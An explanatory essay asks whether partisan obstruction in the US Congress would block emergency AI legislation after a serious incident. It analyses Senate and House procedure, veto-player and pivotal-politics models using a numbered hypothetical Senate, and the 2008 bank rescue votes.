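# Would partisan obstruction block emergency legislation after a serious AI incident?

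## What the question asks, and how Congress can pass a law quickly

Emergency legislation is law that a legislature passes in days or weeks, outside its normal timetable, in response to a sudden event. The US Congress passed such laws in 2008, when the banking system was failing, and in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. After other disasters it passed nothing, or passed something years later. Many plans for governing artificial intelligence (AI) assume that Congress would act fast after a bad enough scare. The essay *Preparing for a warning shot* gives the usual reasoning, which is that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight look politically out of reach now, but a concrete failure may make legislators willing to discuss them. In September 2026, after a run of AI incidents, opponents in Congress blocked AI bills, so the assumption has been tested at least once.

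In this debate, a warning shot is an event that reveals a grave AI danger, through real harm or a near miss, while there is still time to respond. Writers differ on how severe the event must be. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses the term for a "non-existential public display of misalignment", meaning that an AI system visibly acts against its makers' intentions and humanity survives. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an entry titled *Warning shot* that requires a global catastrophe that makes people worry about later ones. The wider meaning is more useful here because Congress has passed major laws after events far short of a global catastrophe.

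In the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern Branwen says he thinks the idea of a warning shot is confused, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that alarms one person can look to another like a minor bug with an easy patch, and the second person has a case because nothing terrible happened. Two parties in Congress can therefore honestly disagree about whether an incident was a warning, and a senator who votes no for that reason is not obstructing the bill.

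### Obstruction and what resembles it

Partisan obstruction means blocking a measure to deny the other party a success or to extract a concession, rather than because of its content. The political scientist Frances Lee argued in *Beyond Ideology* (2009) that many party fights in the Senate come from competition for power, not from disagreement about what government should do. A president can set off such a fight just by endorsing a proposal, since its fate then affects how the public sees the president. Lee later told Fitch, in *Partisan Conflict Separate from the Policy*, that close elections take away the minority's reason to bargain. A party that expects to win back control in two years can wait and then write the law itself.

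Many bills fail for reasons other than partisan obstruction, including sincere disagreement over content, often within the majority party. Curry and Lee (2022), in *One Obstacle among Many*, traced 284 priorities that majority parties in Congress set between 1985 and 2020. Even when one party held both chambers and the presidency, it enacted nothing on 43 percent of its priorities. About two thirds of those failures came from disagreement within the majority rather than the minority's power to block, according to Outside the Beltway's *The Filibuster Isn’t The Problem*. These were ordinary agenda items rather than emergencies, and the coding took some judgment (the two research assistants at first disagreed on roughly a quarter of the failed bills). Still, if an AI bill fails after an incident, the cause may be disagreement within the majority party.

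A bill that nobody opposes can also fail because the calendar is full. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and Senate floor time is scarce. In an emergency, a full calendar becomes a weaker explanation for delay each day, because leaders can clear the floor for anything they think urgent. If a bill is still unscheduled three weeks after a serious incident, someone who controls the schedule has ranked it below other business.

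Partisan obstruction is hardest to identify when a leader declines to schedule a vote. The leader may want to deny the other party a win, may want to avoid a vote that would split their own members, or may expect the minority to block the bill anyway. In that last case, the minority is obstructing the bill, even though the leader appears responsible.

In many of these cases, an objection is obstruction when the blocker would accept the same text if its own party got the credit. Otherwise, the objection is probably about content.

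Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI agent that schedules appointments for a hospital chain locks staff out of patient records in four states for two days, and investigators trace the fault to the underlying model, not a hacker. A majority-party senator introduces a short bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. It would also let the department order a model out of service for up to 30 days while it investigates. Several minority senators block the bill. One thinks the power to take models out of service is too broad, and voted against a similar power when a colleague in the same party proposed it, which is disagreement rather than obstruction. Another calls the bill rushed but cosponsored nearly the same text two years ago, when the other party was out of power, and that looks like obstruction.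 It also looks like obstruction when a senator who has no objection to the bill blocks it to get a dam project in return.

A senator who would support the bill under a president of their own party, but not under this one, may have a fair reason. The bill gives a new power to a department that the president controls, and it is reasonable to worry about who will use it. So the test has to keep the president and the Commerce Department the same and change only which party gets credit, by putting the name of the senator's own party on the bill.

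Nobody can run this experiment, but events sometimes come close. In January 2010 the Senate voted on a commission to recommend ways of cutting the federal deficit. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had spoken well of the idea the previous May. President Obama endorsed it on the Saturday before the vote, and McConnell voted no. In a column quoted by PolitiFact, Fred Hiatt of The Washington Post concluded that McConnell had turned against the commission only because it no longer served Republican ends. McConnell gave a reason that concerned the content of the proposal. The Washington Times (2010) reported his objection that the commission could be "an indirect way to raise taxes".

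The vote was 53 to 46, seven short of the 60 it needed. Obama complained that seven Republicans had cosponsored the plan and then voted against it, and Crooks and Liars (2010) posted a television transcript that names them. The plan would have passed if those seven had voted for it. But 23 Democrats also voted no, according to Magnolia Tribune's *Cochran* (2010), even though a president of their own party had just endorsed the plan, so their votes are hard to attribute to partisanship. The seven probably fail the test and most of the other opponents probably don't, and either group could have supplied the missing votes. Past cosponsorship is about the best evidence an outsider can get. It also helps to watch whether a senator names a change that would win their vote, and then votes yes after getting it.

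### The ordinary path of a bill

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the path a bill normally takes. That path is long and has many veto players, the political science term for people whose agreement a change requires. Political scientists call the range of existing policies that these players can keep in place the gridlock interval.

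In the House, the Speaker would refer the invented hospital bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, and each committee's chair would decide whether to take it up. Most bills stop here without a vote. If a chair takes the bill up, members amend it and a majority votes to send it to the full House. The majority party's leaders then decide whether it goes to the floor. For a contested bill, they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority has nine seats and the minority four, to write a special rule that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on that rule first, and if the rule fails, the bill stalls. Taking up a special rule on the same day the Rules Committee reports it requires a two-thirds vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supermajority Votes in the House*, so the majority normally waits a day. The bill itself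 then needs only a simple majority to pass. A united House majority can do all of this within days, and the minority can do little to stop it.

Committees matter less in the Senate when time is short, because a senator can use Rule XIV to put a bill directly on the calendar, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* explains. The majority leader then has to get the bill to the floor, either by asking for unanimous consent or by making a motion to proceed, which senators can debate without limit.

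Before this point a senator may have placed a hold, which is a message, often a letter, telling the party leader that the senator objects. Holds aren't binding, but leaders honor them because a senator whose hold is ignored may respond by using up floor time. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* lists the types that scholars distinguish, which match the distinction between obstruction and related tactics fairly well. An informational hold only asks for notice, a choke hold threatens to kill the bill, a "Mae West" hold invites bargaining, and a retaliatory hold is placed in revenge.

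If negotiation fails, the objector can filibuster, which means using extended debate or other delaying tactics to keep the Senate from voting. The Senate can end debate with a cloture vote, which normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can stop almost any bill. In an emergency, the time cloture takes matters nearly as much as the number of votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, 16 senators sign a cloture motion, the Senate votes on it on the second day of session afterward, and up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. Opponents can force this process twice, once on the motion to proceed and once on the bill.

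Suppose 60 senators support the hospital bill and a handful of opponents use all the debate time they are allowed. The leader files for cloture on Monday, and the Senate votes for it on Wednesday. If the Senate stays in session overnight, the 30 hours run out on Thursday evening. The leader then files for cloture on the bill itself. That vote comes on Saturday at the earliest, and final passage late on Sunday. A small group without the votes to win can therefore delay an emergency bill by about a week, but it would need 41 members to delay it longer.

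Senate majorities have the power to change the 60-vote threshold but have mostly chosen not to, according to the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government. They changed it for nominations in 2013, 2017 and 2025. In a severe enough crisis, a majority could do the same for legislation, so anyone who predicts that the filibuster would stop an emergency bill has to assume that the majority would let the bill fail rather than change the rule.

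The two chambers must then agree on identical text. Often one accepts the other's bill. Otherwise, they exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate, and the result can face a filibuster when it returns to the Senate. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Overrides are rare, so a president who dislikes a bill usually shapes or stops it well before it reaches the White House.

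### The fast routes

Congress has faster ways to pass a law, and most require more agreement than the ordinary process. Budget reconciliation requires less, but it can be used only for a narrow kind of law.

The quickest route is unanimous consent in the Senate. *Disposition of Measures in the Senate without a Roll Call Vote* (Heitshusen and Rybicki, 2010) describes how party leaders send every Senate office a recorded telephone message, known as the "hotline", saying they want to pass a bill without debate. Any senator who objects tells the party's cloakroom. If nobody does, the majority leader goes to the floor and the bill passes within minutes. Between 1989 and 2008, an average of 93 percent of the measures the Senate approved passed without a roll call vote, mostly by this method or by voice vote. That figure overstates how quickly the Senate can pass laws, because it includes resolutions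 that never become law and leaves out everything that someone objected to. A single senator can stop the hospital bill on this route, and in a crisis that senator has a lot of leverage because the alternative is the week of cloture votes.

The House's counterpart is suspension of the rules. Debate lasts 40 minutes, members cannot offer floor amendments, and passage takes two thirds of those voting. The House handles most of its bills this way. It works well for a bill that both parties want, because no single member can block it. A bill that one party opposes as a bloc cannot pass this way unless the other party holds 290 seats. The leadership also controls the process, since a member can move to suspend the rules only if the Speaker recognizes them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2025) notes.

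A bill's supporters can also attach it to something Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization or a bill to keep the government funded. Senate rules make this fairly easy, because amendments usually need not relate to the bill they amend. House rules do require a connection, but a special rule can waive that. An opponent who wants to kill the AI provisions must then also hold up things like soldiers' pay. But the provisions move only as fast as the bill that carries them, which may be months from passage when the incident happens. Once the Senate invokes cloture on that bill, senators can offer only related amendments that they submitted beforehand, so unrelated AI provisions must be added before then. Leaders of both parties also tend to resist additions that could sink such bills, which gives a determined opponent another chance to object.

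Budget reconciliation is the only way a bare majority can get past a filibuster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), the House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. Those committees then write a bill, which the Senate may debate for no more than 20 hours, so supporters never need cloture. Since 1980 Congress has considered 29 such bills and enacted 24. Presidents vetoed four, and one failed in the Senate.

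Reconciliation is poorly suited to an AI emergency, partly because it is slow. The time from budget resolution to finished law has ranged from 28 to 385 days, averaging 148. The Budget Act's Byrd rule also excludes anything that is not really about the budget. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) describes the rule's six tests. A provision fails if it changes neither spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can raise the objection, and if the presiding officer upholds it, the offending text is removed but the rest of the bill remains. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, the same threshold the majority uses reconciliation to avoid.

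The hospital bill would not pass this way. A duty to report incidents and a recall power move no federal money, and adding a small fee for developers would very likely fail the "merely incidental" test. A tax on large computing clusters might survive, or money for a government laboratory that tests AI models, if the committees with jurisdiction had already received instructions. The rule does constrain a majority's own priorities. In June 2025 Republicans held 53 Senate seats and wanted their budget bill to make it harder to challenge government actions in court. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, found that this language and some immigration provisions broke the Byrd rule, according to Roll Call's *Injunction, immigration provisions caught in Byrd rule review* (2025). Republicans then had to redraft the provisions, find 60 votes or go against the parliamentarian's advice.

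### What would count as an answer

Congress can respond to a serious AI incident in four ways that matter for this question. It can pass no law, a late law, a fast but weak law, or a law that is both fast and adequate.

How quickly Congress must pass a law depends more on the danger than on how long Congress usually takes. The 2026 LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* includes timeliness among its criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning that the event must happen before the window for an effective response closes. The law that follows must also pass before then. Six months would be quick for a major statute but could still be too slow if developers had released several generations of more capable systems in the meantime.

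Adequacy is harder to judge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how governments could come out of an AI emergency with "robust solutions rather than shallow, local patches", which is roughly the difference between the last two outcomes. In the hospital case, a law that bans AI agents from scheduling appointments would be a patch. A law that makes developers report failures, and lets someone act on the reports, would also cover the next failure, wherever it happens. Some people would consider the second law excessive, and the test for obstruction must not treat that view in itself as obstruction.

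Majority parties often get only part of what they want from Congress. Curry and Lee found that when different parties controlled parts of the government, majority parties got some of what they wanted on 34 percent of their priorities and most of what they wanted on only 15 percent. When one party controlled everything, they got some on 22 percent and most on 35 percent. Bargaining with the other side tends to remove parts of a bill. This can happen without any visible fight, because the prospect of a filibuster is often enough to make a bill's supporters accept changes they dislike. Suppose the hospital bill passes two weeks after the incident with the reporting duty intact but without the recall power, because the sixtieth senator would not vote for it otherwise. A count of laws passed would include this as a success. Whether obstruction decided the law's content depends on why the senator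 opposed the recall power, and on whether the senator would also have opposed it if a different party had sponsored the bill.

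## Veto players and the range of policies that cannot be changed

Whether Congress can pass a law after an incident depends on who can block the bill and whether each of them prefers it to doing nothing. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis developed this idea into a general theory of how far a country's policy can move, given the number of its veto players and the distances between their views.

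*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) distinguishes institutional veto players, which the constitution names, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a coalition government, each of which can withhold votes the government needs. In the United States, the institutional veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis starts with the institutional ones. If the same parties always make up the majority in one of those bodies, he counts the parties instead. He then drops any player whose preferences lie between those of the others, because a change that pleases the others will please that player too. He calls this absorption. If one perfectly disciplined party held the House, the Senate and the White House, the country would have a single veto player. American parties are less disciplined, so Tsebelis counts three, whose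 preferences are sometimes close together and sometimes far apart.

Tsebelis's 1995 article uses the example of legislators deciding the size of the defense and social security budgets. Each veto player's favorite combination is a point on a graph, and so is the current budget, the status quo. A circle centered on each player's point passes through the status quo. The player would vote for any budget inside that circle, because it is closer to what they want than the current one. The area where all the circles overlap, which Tsebelis calls the winset, contains every budget that could replace the current one. If the winset is empty, the budget cannot change.

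Adding a veto player can shrink the range of policies that every player prefers to the status quo, but can never enlarge it. Greater distance between the players' positions also shrinks it. A 1987 change in European voting rules was something like an experiment on this. Until then, any member government could in practice veto European legislation. The Single European Act let a qualified majority of governments pass it instead, and by Tsebelis's account they completed the single market within five years.

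Tsebelis counts internal unity as a source of stable policy in a chamber that votes by simple majority. Members who disagree can form different majorities for different bills, whereas a united chamber has only one position to satisfy. When a chamber needs a supermajority, the effect reverses and unity makes policy easier to change. In a divided Senate, the 60th vote has to come from a senator far from the center, who is hard to please.

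Tsebelis calls a lack of room to change policy "policy stability". He doesn't treat it as a fault, since people who like the current policy want it to last. But he points out that a country needs to act decisively when inaction would bring a new and harmful result instead of preserving what it had. He writes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo". An emergency is a case of this kind.

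### One hundred senators

Keith Krehbiel applied similar reasoning to Congress in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). He lines up individual legislators from left to right, leaves parties out, and looks for the people whose votes decide whether a filibuster or a veto succeeds (Binder, *The Dysfunctional Congress*, 2014). According to lecture slides from the University of Georgia, the legislator in the middle first proposes a bill, and the filibuster pivot lets it through or blocks it. The president then signs or vetoes it, and the veto pivot decides whether Congress overrides a veto.

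In a hypothetical Senate, the 100 senators are numbered from 1 to 100 by how strictly each wants the government to regulate AI, with the strictest at 100. Each senator votes for a bill if it is closer to their own number than the status quo is. For simplicity, this example assumes that the House always goes along.

If senators are numbered from 1 to 100 by how strict they want the rules to be, a bill that tightens the rules gathers votes from 100 downward, and its 60th vote is senator 41. A bill that loosens the rules gathers votes from 1 upward, and its 60th vote is senator 60. If existing law sits at 45, senator 41 already finds it too strict and will oppose any stricter bill, while senator 60 finds it too lax and will oppose any looser one, so no change can get 60 votes. The same is true of any existing law between 41 and 60, a range called the gridlock interval. A bill at 50 would get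 53 votes against the law at 45 and still fail, because it needs 60.

Suppose an incident shows that AI agents can do harm that nobody considered when Congress wrote the law. The text of the law hasn't changed, but it now produces the outcome people would have expected from a much laxer law, say one at 10. Senator 41 used to be 4 points from the status quo and is now 31 points away. Any bill from 10 to 72 is at least as close to senator 41's position, so senator 41 will accept it. A bill at 50 gets 70 votes.

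Smaller shocks make much less policy change possible. If the outcome slips from 45 to 42, 57 senators would vote to restore it to 45, but the bill would fail because 42 is still inside the interval. If the outcome slips to 38, senator 41 will accept nothing above 44, so Congress can't fully return it to 45. A bill at 50 can pass only if the outcome has fallen below 32.

If the president opposes stricter rules and vetoes the bill, supporters need even more votes, 67 in all, and senator 34 casts the 67th. A bill at 50 then passes only if the outcome has fallen below 18. The table shows the limits of what each of the two pivotal senators will accept.

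| Outcome of existing law | Strictest bill senator 41 accepts (60 votes) | Strictest bill senator 34 accepts (67 votes) | Votes for a bill at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | no stricter bill | no stricter bill | 53 |
| 38 | 44 | no stricter bill | 56 |
| 25 | 57 | 43 | 63 |
| 10 | 72 | 58 | 70 |

These numbers assume that senators are spread evenly, which makes it easier for Congress to act. If 50 senators are at 20 and the other 50 are at 80, a crude picture of two polarized parties, the gridlock interval runs from 20 to 80. When the incident lowers the outcome to 10, the senators at 20 will accept nothing stricter than a bill at 30. With evenly spread senators, the same shock allowed a law at 72. In Krehbiel's model, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the width of the interval determines how much Congress can pass.

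The example has also assumed that all senators agree about what the incident did. Suppose the senators are again spread evenly, with senators 48 to 100 in the majority party and senators 1 to 47 in the minority. The majority thinks the outcome under existing law has fallen to 10. The minority thinks the incident was a fluke with an easy patch, so existing law still delivers 45. Senator 41 therefore believes a bill at 50 would move policy from 4 points away to 9, and votes no. The rest of the minority also votes no, and the bill fails with 53 votes.

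Senators 41 to 47 could change that result, and not all of them would need to fully accept the majority's view. Senator 47 would switch if they believed the outcome had fallen below 44, and senator 41 if they believed it had fallen below 32. An investigation that both parties trusted might improve the bill's chances more than any change to its text.

Nobody in that story obstructs for partisan reasons, but a minority senator who privately agreed that the outcome was 10 and publicly said 45 would cast the same vote.

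### Adding partisanship to the model

In the standard model, a senator accepts any improvement, however small, and doesn't mind who gets the credit. Steffen Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, describes a way to relax that assumption. An opposition party may expect to lose votes by helping the government get things done, so it will want a bigger policy gain in return. Ganghof measures this with a "sacrifice ratio", the distance from the party's ideal policy to the new policy divided by the distance from its ideal to the status quo. A party that cares only about policy accepts any ratio up to 1. The party in his example accepts ratios only up to about 0.6.

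With a limit of 0.6, senator 41 votes for a bill at 50 only if the outcome of existing law has fallen to 26 or lower, instead of just under 32. After a fall to 10, the bill is 9 points from the senator and existing law is 31 points away, a ratio of about 0.29, so the senator still votes for it. With a limit of 0.2, no shock on the scale would be large enough. In this model, mild partisanship means that passing the same law takes a somewhat worse incident. Only a party that expects cooperation to hurt it badly blocks the law after a severe incident.

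The limit can also be higher than 1. A party that expects voters to punish it for obstruction might accept a bill it likes less than the status quo. If senator 41's limit were 1.5, a bill at 50 would pass after the status quo fell to 35. The direction in which an incident would push the minority is hard to predict, but it probably matters more than the 60-vote rule.

### A second issue

Bills usually settle more than one question. An AI bill may also decide on preemption, meaning how far federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This example puts preemption on its own scale, from 0 (states keep all their laws) to 100 (federal law replaces them all), and assumes it is now at 0. The distance between two policies is the straight-line distance across both scales, as on a map.

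A dispute over preemption can block a bill that would otherwise pass. In the severe shock, where the outcome is at 10, suppose that senator 41 wants no preemption. The status quo is 31 points from what this senator wants, so the senator would prefer doing nothing to any bill with preemption above 31, however well it handles the AI rules. If House leaders refuse to pass a bill with preemption below 40, no bill is acceptable to both, even though they could easily have agreed on how strict the rules should be.

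Adding preemption can also save a bill that would otherwise fail. Suppose there is no shock this time, and existing law stays at 45, inside the gridlock interval. Senator 41 wants preemption at 30 because her state has many software companies that want one national rulebook. The majority's leader, senator 70, wants no preemption. A package with rules at 55 and preemption at 15 is about 21 points from each senator's preferred policy, while existing law is 25 points from the leader's and about 30 from senator 41's. Both prefer the package to existing law, although senator 41 would have voted against the stricter rules on their own.

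Congress does make trades like this. Curry and Lee (2020), in *Unified or divided government?*, list several, including the 2007 law that raised the minimum wage, which Democrats wanted, and cut taxes for small businesses, which Republicans wanted. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, leaves out trades spread over time, such as a senator supporting an AI bill this year in return for a promise about something else next year. He says that including them would make almost any outcome acceptable to someone and systematic analysis impossible. That's a reasonable choice for a theorist, but the model may therefore understate the deals that a determined group of leaders could put together in an emergency.

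### Tests

Tsebelis tested his theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using laws and decrees on working time and working conditions from fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose veto players were further apart on policy produced fewer significant laws. He adds in his book that countries with many veto players pass more minor laws, so a count of everything a legislature passes after a disaster would be a poor measure of its response.

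The effect is small, though. Ganghof calculates that the most divided governments passed about one labor law fewer than single-party governments. The result is also no longer statistically significant without four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws. Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis had to place parties on a general left-right scale, which is only a rough guide to what they want on working hours, so most readers would have blamed the scale if the results had contradicted the theory.

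In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that the United States did not pass significantly more landmark laws under unified government than under divided government. This appears to count against the theory, which predicts fewer major laws when different parties hold the White House and Congress, because the veto players should be further apart. Mayhew listed the landmark laws of each Congress from 1946 to 1990, using journalists' judgments at the time and policy specialists' judgments in hindsight, and later extended the list to 2012.

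Tsebelis and Krehbiel give much the same explanation, that the Senate's 60-vote requirement makes the minority's agreement necessary even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers. When Tsebelis wrote in 2000, no minority party had held fewer than 40 Senate seats since 1979. Their explanation fits the facts, but Mayhew's finding was already well known when both men wrote, so the fit isn't strong independent support. Mayhew did later find that a president's own proposals pass more often under unified government.

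A count of laws also leaves out the problems that Congress did not address. To include them, Sarah Binder listed the issues that *The New York Times* discussed in its unsigned editorials, and counted an issue as salient if it came up at least four times in one Congress, according to Brookings' *Polarized We Govern?*. She then checked whether Congress and the president had acted on each one. The share of salient issues that ended in deadlock rose unevenly from 1947 to 2012, reaching 71 percent in 2011–12. The true share was probably higher, because her method counts weak laws as action. In 2012, for example, Congress renewed highway programs for two years instead of the customary six and did not solve their funding problem, and she scored that as a success.

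Binder found more deadlock when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. Party control of government mattered much less. Veto-player theory predicts the first two results, and the second is especially relevant to emergencies because the chambers can disagree even when one party controls both. But Binder measures polarization with floor votes, which, as she acknowledges, cannot distinguish senators who disagree about policy from senators who vote as a team to deny the other side a win. Her data therefore can't show how much of the gridlock is partisan obstruction.

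Binder estimated her model on the Congresses of 1947 to 2000 and used it to predict deadlock in the next six. It did well for three of them but predicted far too much deadlock for 2001–02, the Congress in session during the attacks of September 11, 2001. Eight of that Congress's 35 salient issues came directly from the attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It deadlocked on just under half of the others. The model relied on polarization and differences between the chambers, and it could not represent a shock that moved the status quo on a few issues and left the rest where they were. Krehbiel's model can, and it would lead one to expect this pattern. However, this evidence comes from one Congress and one very large shock. Binder also points out that a gunman's killing of schoolchildren in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012 led to no new federal limits on guns.

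Curry and Lee's record of majority-party priorities supports the idea that parties can do little alone. Majority parties failed on 43 percent of their priorities under unified government and 51 percent under divided government, a difference that could be due to chance. Between 1985 and 2018, they passed a law over clear minority opposition on only 19 priorities. About 90 percent of laws pass the House with majorities of both parties in favor. In the invented Senate, too, any bill that passes gets at least 60 votes, and often more. But many failures begin inside the majority party, and a theory that treats parties as solid blocks will miss them. Krehbiel's model, which treats senators as individuals, is better at explaining those failures.

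### What the theory leaves out

Veto-player theory takes preferences as given, but a shock can change people's beliefs about what a policy will do. Ganghof shows this with tax policy. After the United States cut its income tax rates in 1986, other rich countries came under pressure to follow. Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger compared their responses and found that governments with more than one veto player cut rates less, as the theory predicts. Yet left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand, which had no general wish to cut taxes for high earners, made large cuts. Ganghof argues that the shock changed what finance ministers expected high tax rates to do to their economies. If it could bring left and right together across countries, it should also have brought veto players together within each country. The Australian Senate, for example, could have blocked the cuts but did not.

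A frightening enough warning shot might move senator 41 to 55, and the gridlock interval would then matter much less than the example suggests. An incident that each party explains differently could instead push the senators apart. The theory does not predict which will happen because it takes people's preferences as given.

Krehbiel's version also lets the middle senator write the bill, but in practice leaders have more control. Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, whose work Binder reviews, argue that the majority party's main power is to keep bills it dislikes off the floor. If senators 1 to 53 form the majority in the evenly spread Senate after the severe shock, their middle member, senator 27, is 17 points from the outcome at 10 and 23 points from a bill at 50. A leader who acts for senator 27 won't schedule that bill, even though 70 senators would vote for it. The leader might instead offer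 a bill at 27, which 82 senators would prefer to no law. If senators 48 to 100 had formed the majority, their leader could have passed a bill just under 72, nearly three times as strict, after the same shock and with the same 100 senators. Tsebelis argues more generally that agenda-setting power matters most when the winset is large, so a severe emergency gives the people who control the schedule more influence over the content of the law.

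Leaders may also be unable to win over the 60th senator alone. A Republican staffer told Curry and Lee that it was hard to distinguish an offer that would win eight Democrats from one that would win thirty, because "Members tend to go in groups." If senators 1 to 47 move together, the bill needs the agreement of the minority leader, who is further from the center than senator 41 and has more reason to care which party gets the credit. The sacrifice ratio then matters more than any single senator's position.

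Finally, the theory can be used to predict whether change is possible, but it gives little indication of when change will come. In the 1995 article, Tsebelis adapts a remark by the political scientist V. O. Key to argue that room for change is necessary for change but does not guarantee it. An outcome could stay at 10 for months while committees argue over a draft or leaders attend to something else, without contradicting the model. A law that passed while the outcome was still inside the interval would count against the theory, but this is hard to check because nobody can directly measure where the outcome of existing law falls on the scale. Ganghof warns that the reasoning can be circular, since researchers often infer what politicians want from the votes they are trying to explain. After a bill passes, someone can always say that the shock must have been large. To make a real prediction,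 an analyst would have to ask the half dozen minority senators nearest the center, before the vote, how bad they think things have become and what they would accept.

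## Emergencies both parties wanted to end: the 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief

The House of Representatives voted on nearly the same bank rescue bill twice in one week in 2008. Between the votes, the stock market had its largest one-day point loss up to that time, so the same legislators faced much the same choice before and after the expected harm from doing nothing increased. Pandemic relief allows a comparison over a longer period. Congress passed three relief laws in March 2020, then took until December to agree on another large package, while the death toll grew more than a hundredfold.

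### Eighteen days in 2008

Banks and investors had bought huge amounts of securities backed by home loans, which lost value as borrowers fell behind on their payments. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009) reports that the mortgage default rate rose from under 3 percent in 2005 to over 8 percent in 2008. In early September 2008 the Treasury took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or backed nearly half of American mortgages. On Monday, September 15, the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for the largest bankruptcy in history. The government took over the insurer AIG on Tuesday. By Wednesday a few money market funds, which savers treated as almost as safe as bank accounts, had lost some of their customers' money.

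That weekend, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson sent Congress a request of about three pages, the U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). It would have let the secretary buy mortgage-related assets for two years, on any terms the secretary chose, and hold up to $700 billion of them at a time. No court or agency could have reviewed the secretary's decisions. Representative Jane Harman, a California Democrat who later supported the rescue, called the request a "blank check" in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (2008).

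After a week of negotiation, the bill had grown to 110 pages. It released the money in installments: $250 billion at once, $100 billion when the president certified a need, and the last $350 billion unless Congress voted to stop it. It also created an oversight board and limited executive pay at participating companies. If the program had lost money after five years, the president would have to propose a fee on financial companies to recover the loss. President George W. Bush, a Republican, asked for a yes vote, as did the leaders of both parties in the House, which Democrats controlled.

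The House rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 to 205. Democrats voted 140 to 95 for it and Republicans voted 133 to 65 against it, according to PBS News Hour's *House Rejects $700 Billion Bailout; Stocks Plummet* (2008). Leaders kept the vote open for about 40 minutes while they looked for supporters, and members on the floor shouted out the falling stock prices. The Dow Jones closed down 777.68 points, or 6.98 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Stocks tumble as bailout plan fails in House* (2008). The broader S&P 500 fell 8.79 percent, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008).

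Senate leaders then put the rescue into a House-passed bill on insurance coverage for mental illness, raised federal insurance on bank deposits from $100,000 to $250,000 per depositor, and added a package of tax breaks. Binder and Spindel (2008), in *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, put the value of these benefits at over $100 billion and called adding them the only strategy that had a chance of working so late. The tax breaks were easy to add because the Senate had passed most of them eight days earlier by 93 to 2.

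On October 1 the Senate passed the enlarged bill 74 to 25, with 60 votes needed. The names in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 110th Congress* (2008) show that Republicans voted for it 34 to 15, Democrats voted for it 39 to 9, and the two independents split. Barack Obama and John McCain, the opposing presidential nominees, both voted yes.

The House approved the Senate's version by 263 to 171 on October 3, and Bush signed it that day as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act. Democrats voted 172 to 63 in favor and Republicans voted 108 to 91 against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 681*. Most House Republicans had also opposed their own president in the earlier vote. The bill became law 13 days after the Treasury's request and 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy.

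### Who voted yes, and who changed their minds

Fear of voters accounts for much of the first defeat. The election was five weeks away, and angry constituents sent so many emails that they disrupted the House website. According to The Washington Times (2008), 32 of the 41 members whom election analysts rated most vulnerable voted no (17 of the 20 Republicans and 15 of the 21 Democrats). Binder and Spindel found that nearly all of the two dozen or so retiring members voted yes. Paul Ryan, a Republican who supported the bill, told the House that most members wanted it to pass, "but I want you to vote for it—not me."

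Binder and Spindel found that the most conservative Republicans and the most liberal Democrats were the most likely in their parties to vote against the bill. The conservatives disliked government intervention in markets, while the liberals objected that the bill rescued banks and did little for homeowners facing foreclosure. Barely a third of Republicans in safe seats voted for it, so electoral fear can't fully explain the opposition.

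Opposition to the 2008 bank rescue doesn't look much like partisan obstruction. Democrats had an obvious chance to deny an unpopular Republican president a success just before an election, but a clear majority of them voted for his bill. Mian and colleagues also found that a member's party didn't help predict the October vote after accounting for ideology, measured from the member's past votes.

In the same study, a member whose donations from the financial industry were one standard deviation above the average was about 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. This could be because donors give to members who already agree with them, but past donations made no difference among the 24 members who weren't running again and had no further campaign to fund. That suggests the money influenced votes, although 24 people is a small group. Ramírez, in *The $700 Billion Bailout*, also found that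 bank donations mattered, but found only a limited role for ideology. Both studies place members on a single left-right line, which fits this vote badly because the two ends voted together.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Many Politicians Voting for the TARP Bailout Protected Their Own Wealth* reports that members of Congress who had invested in the troubled firms were almost 60 percent more likely to support the rescue than members whose wealth was relatively safe.

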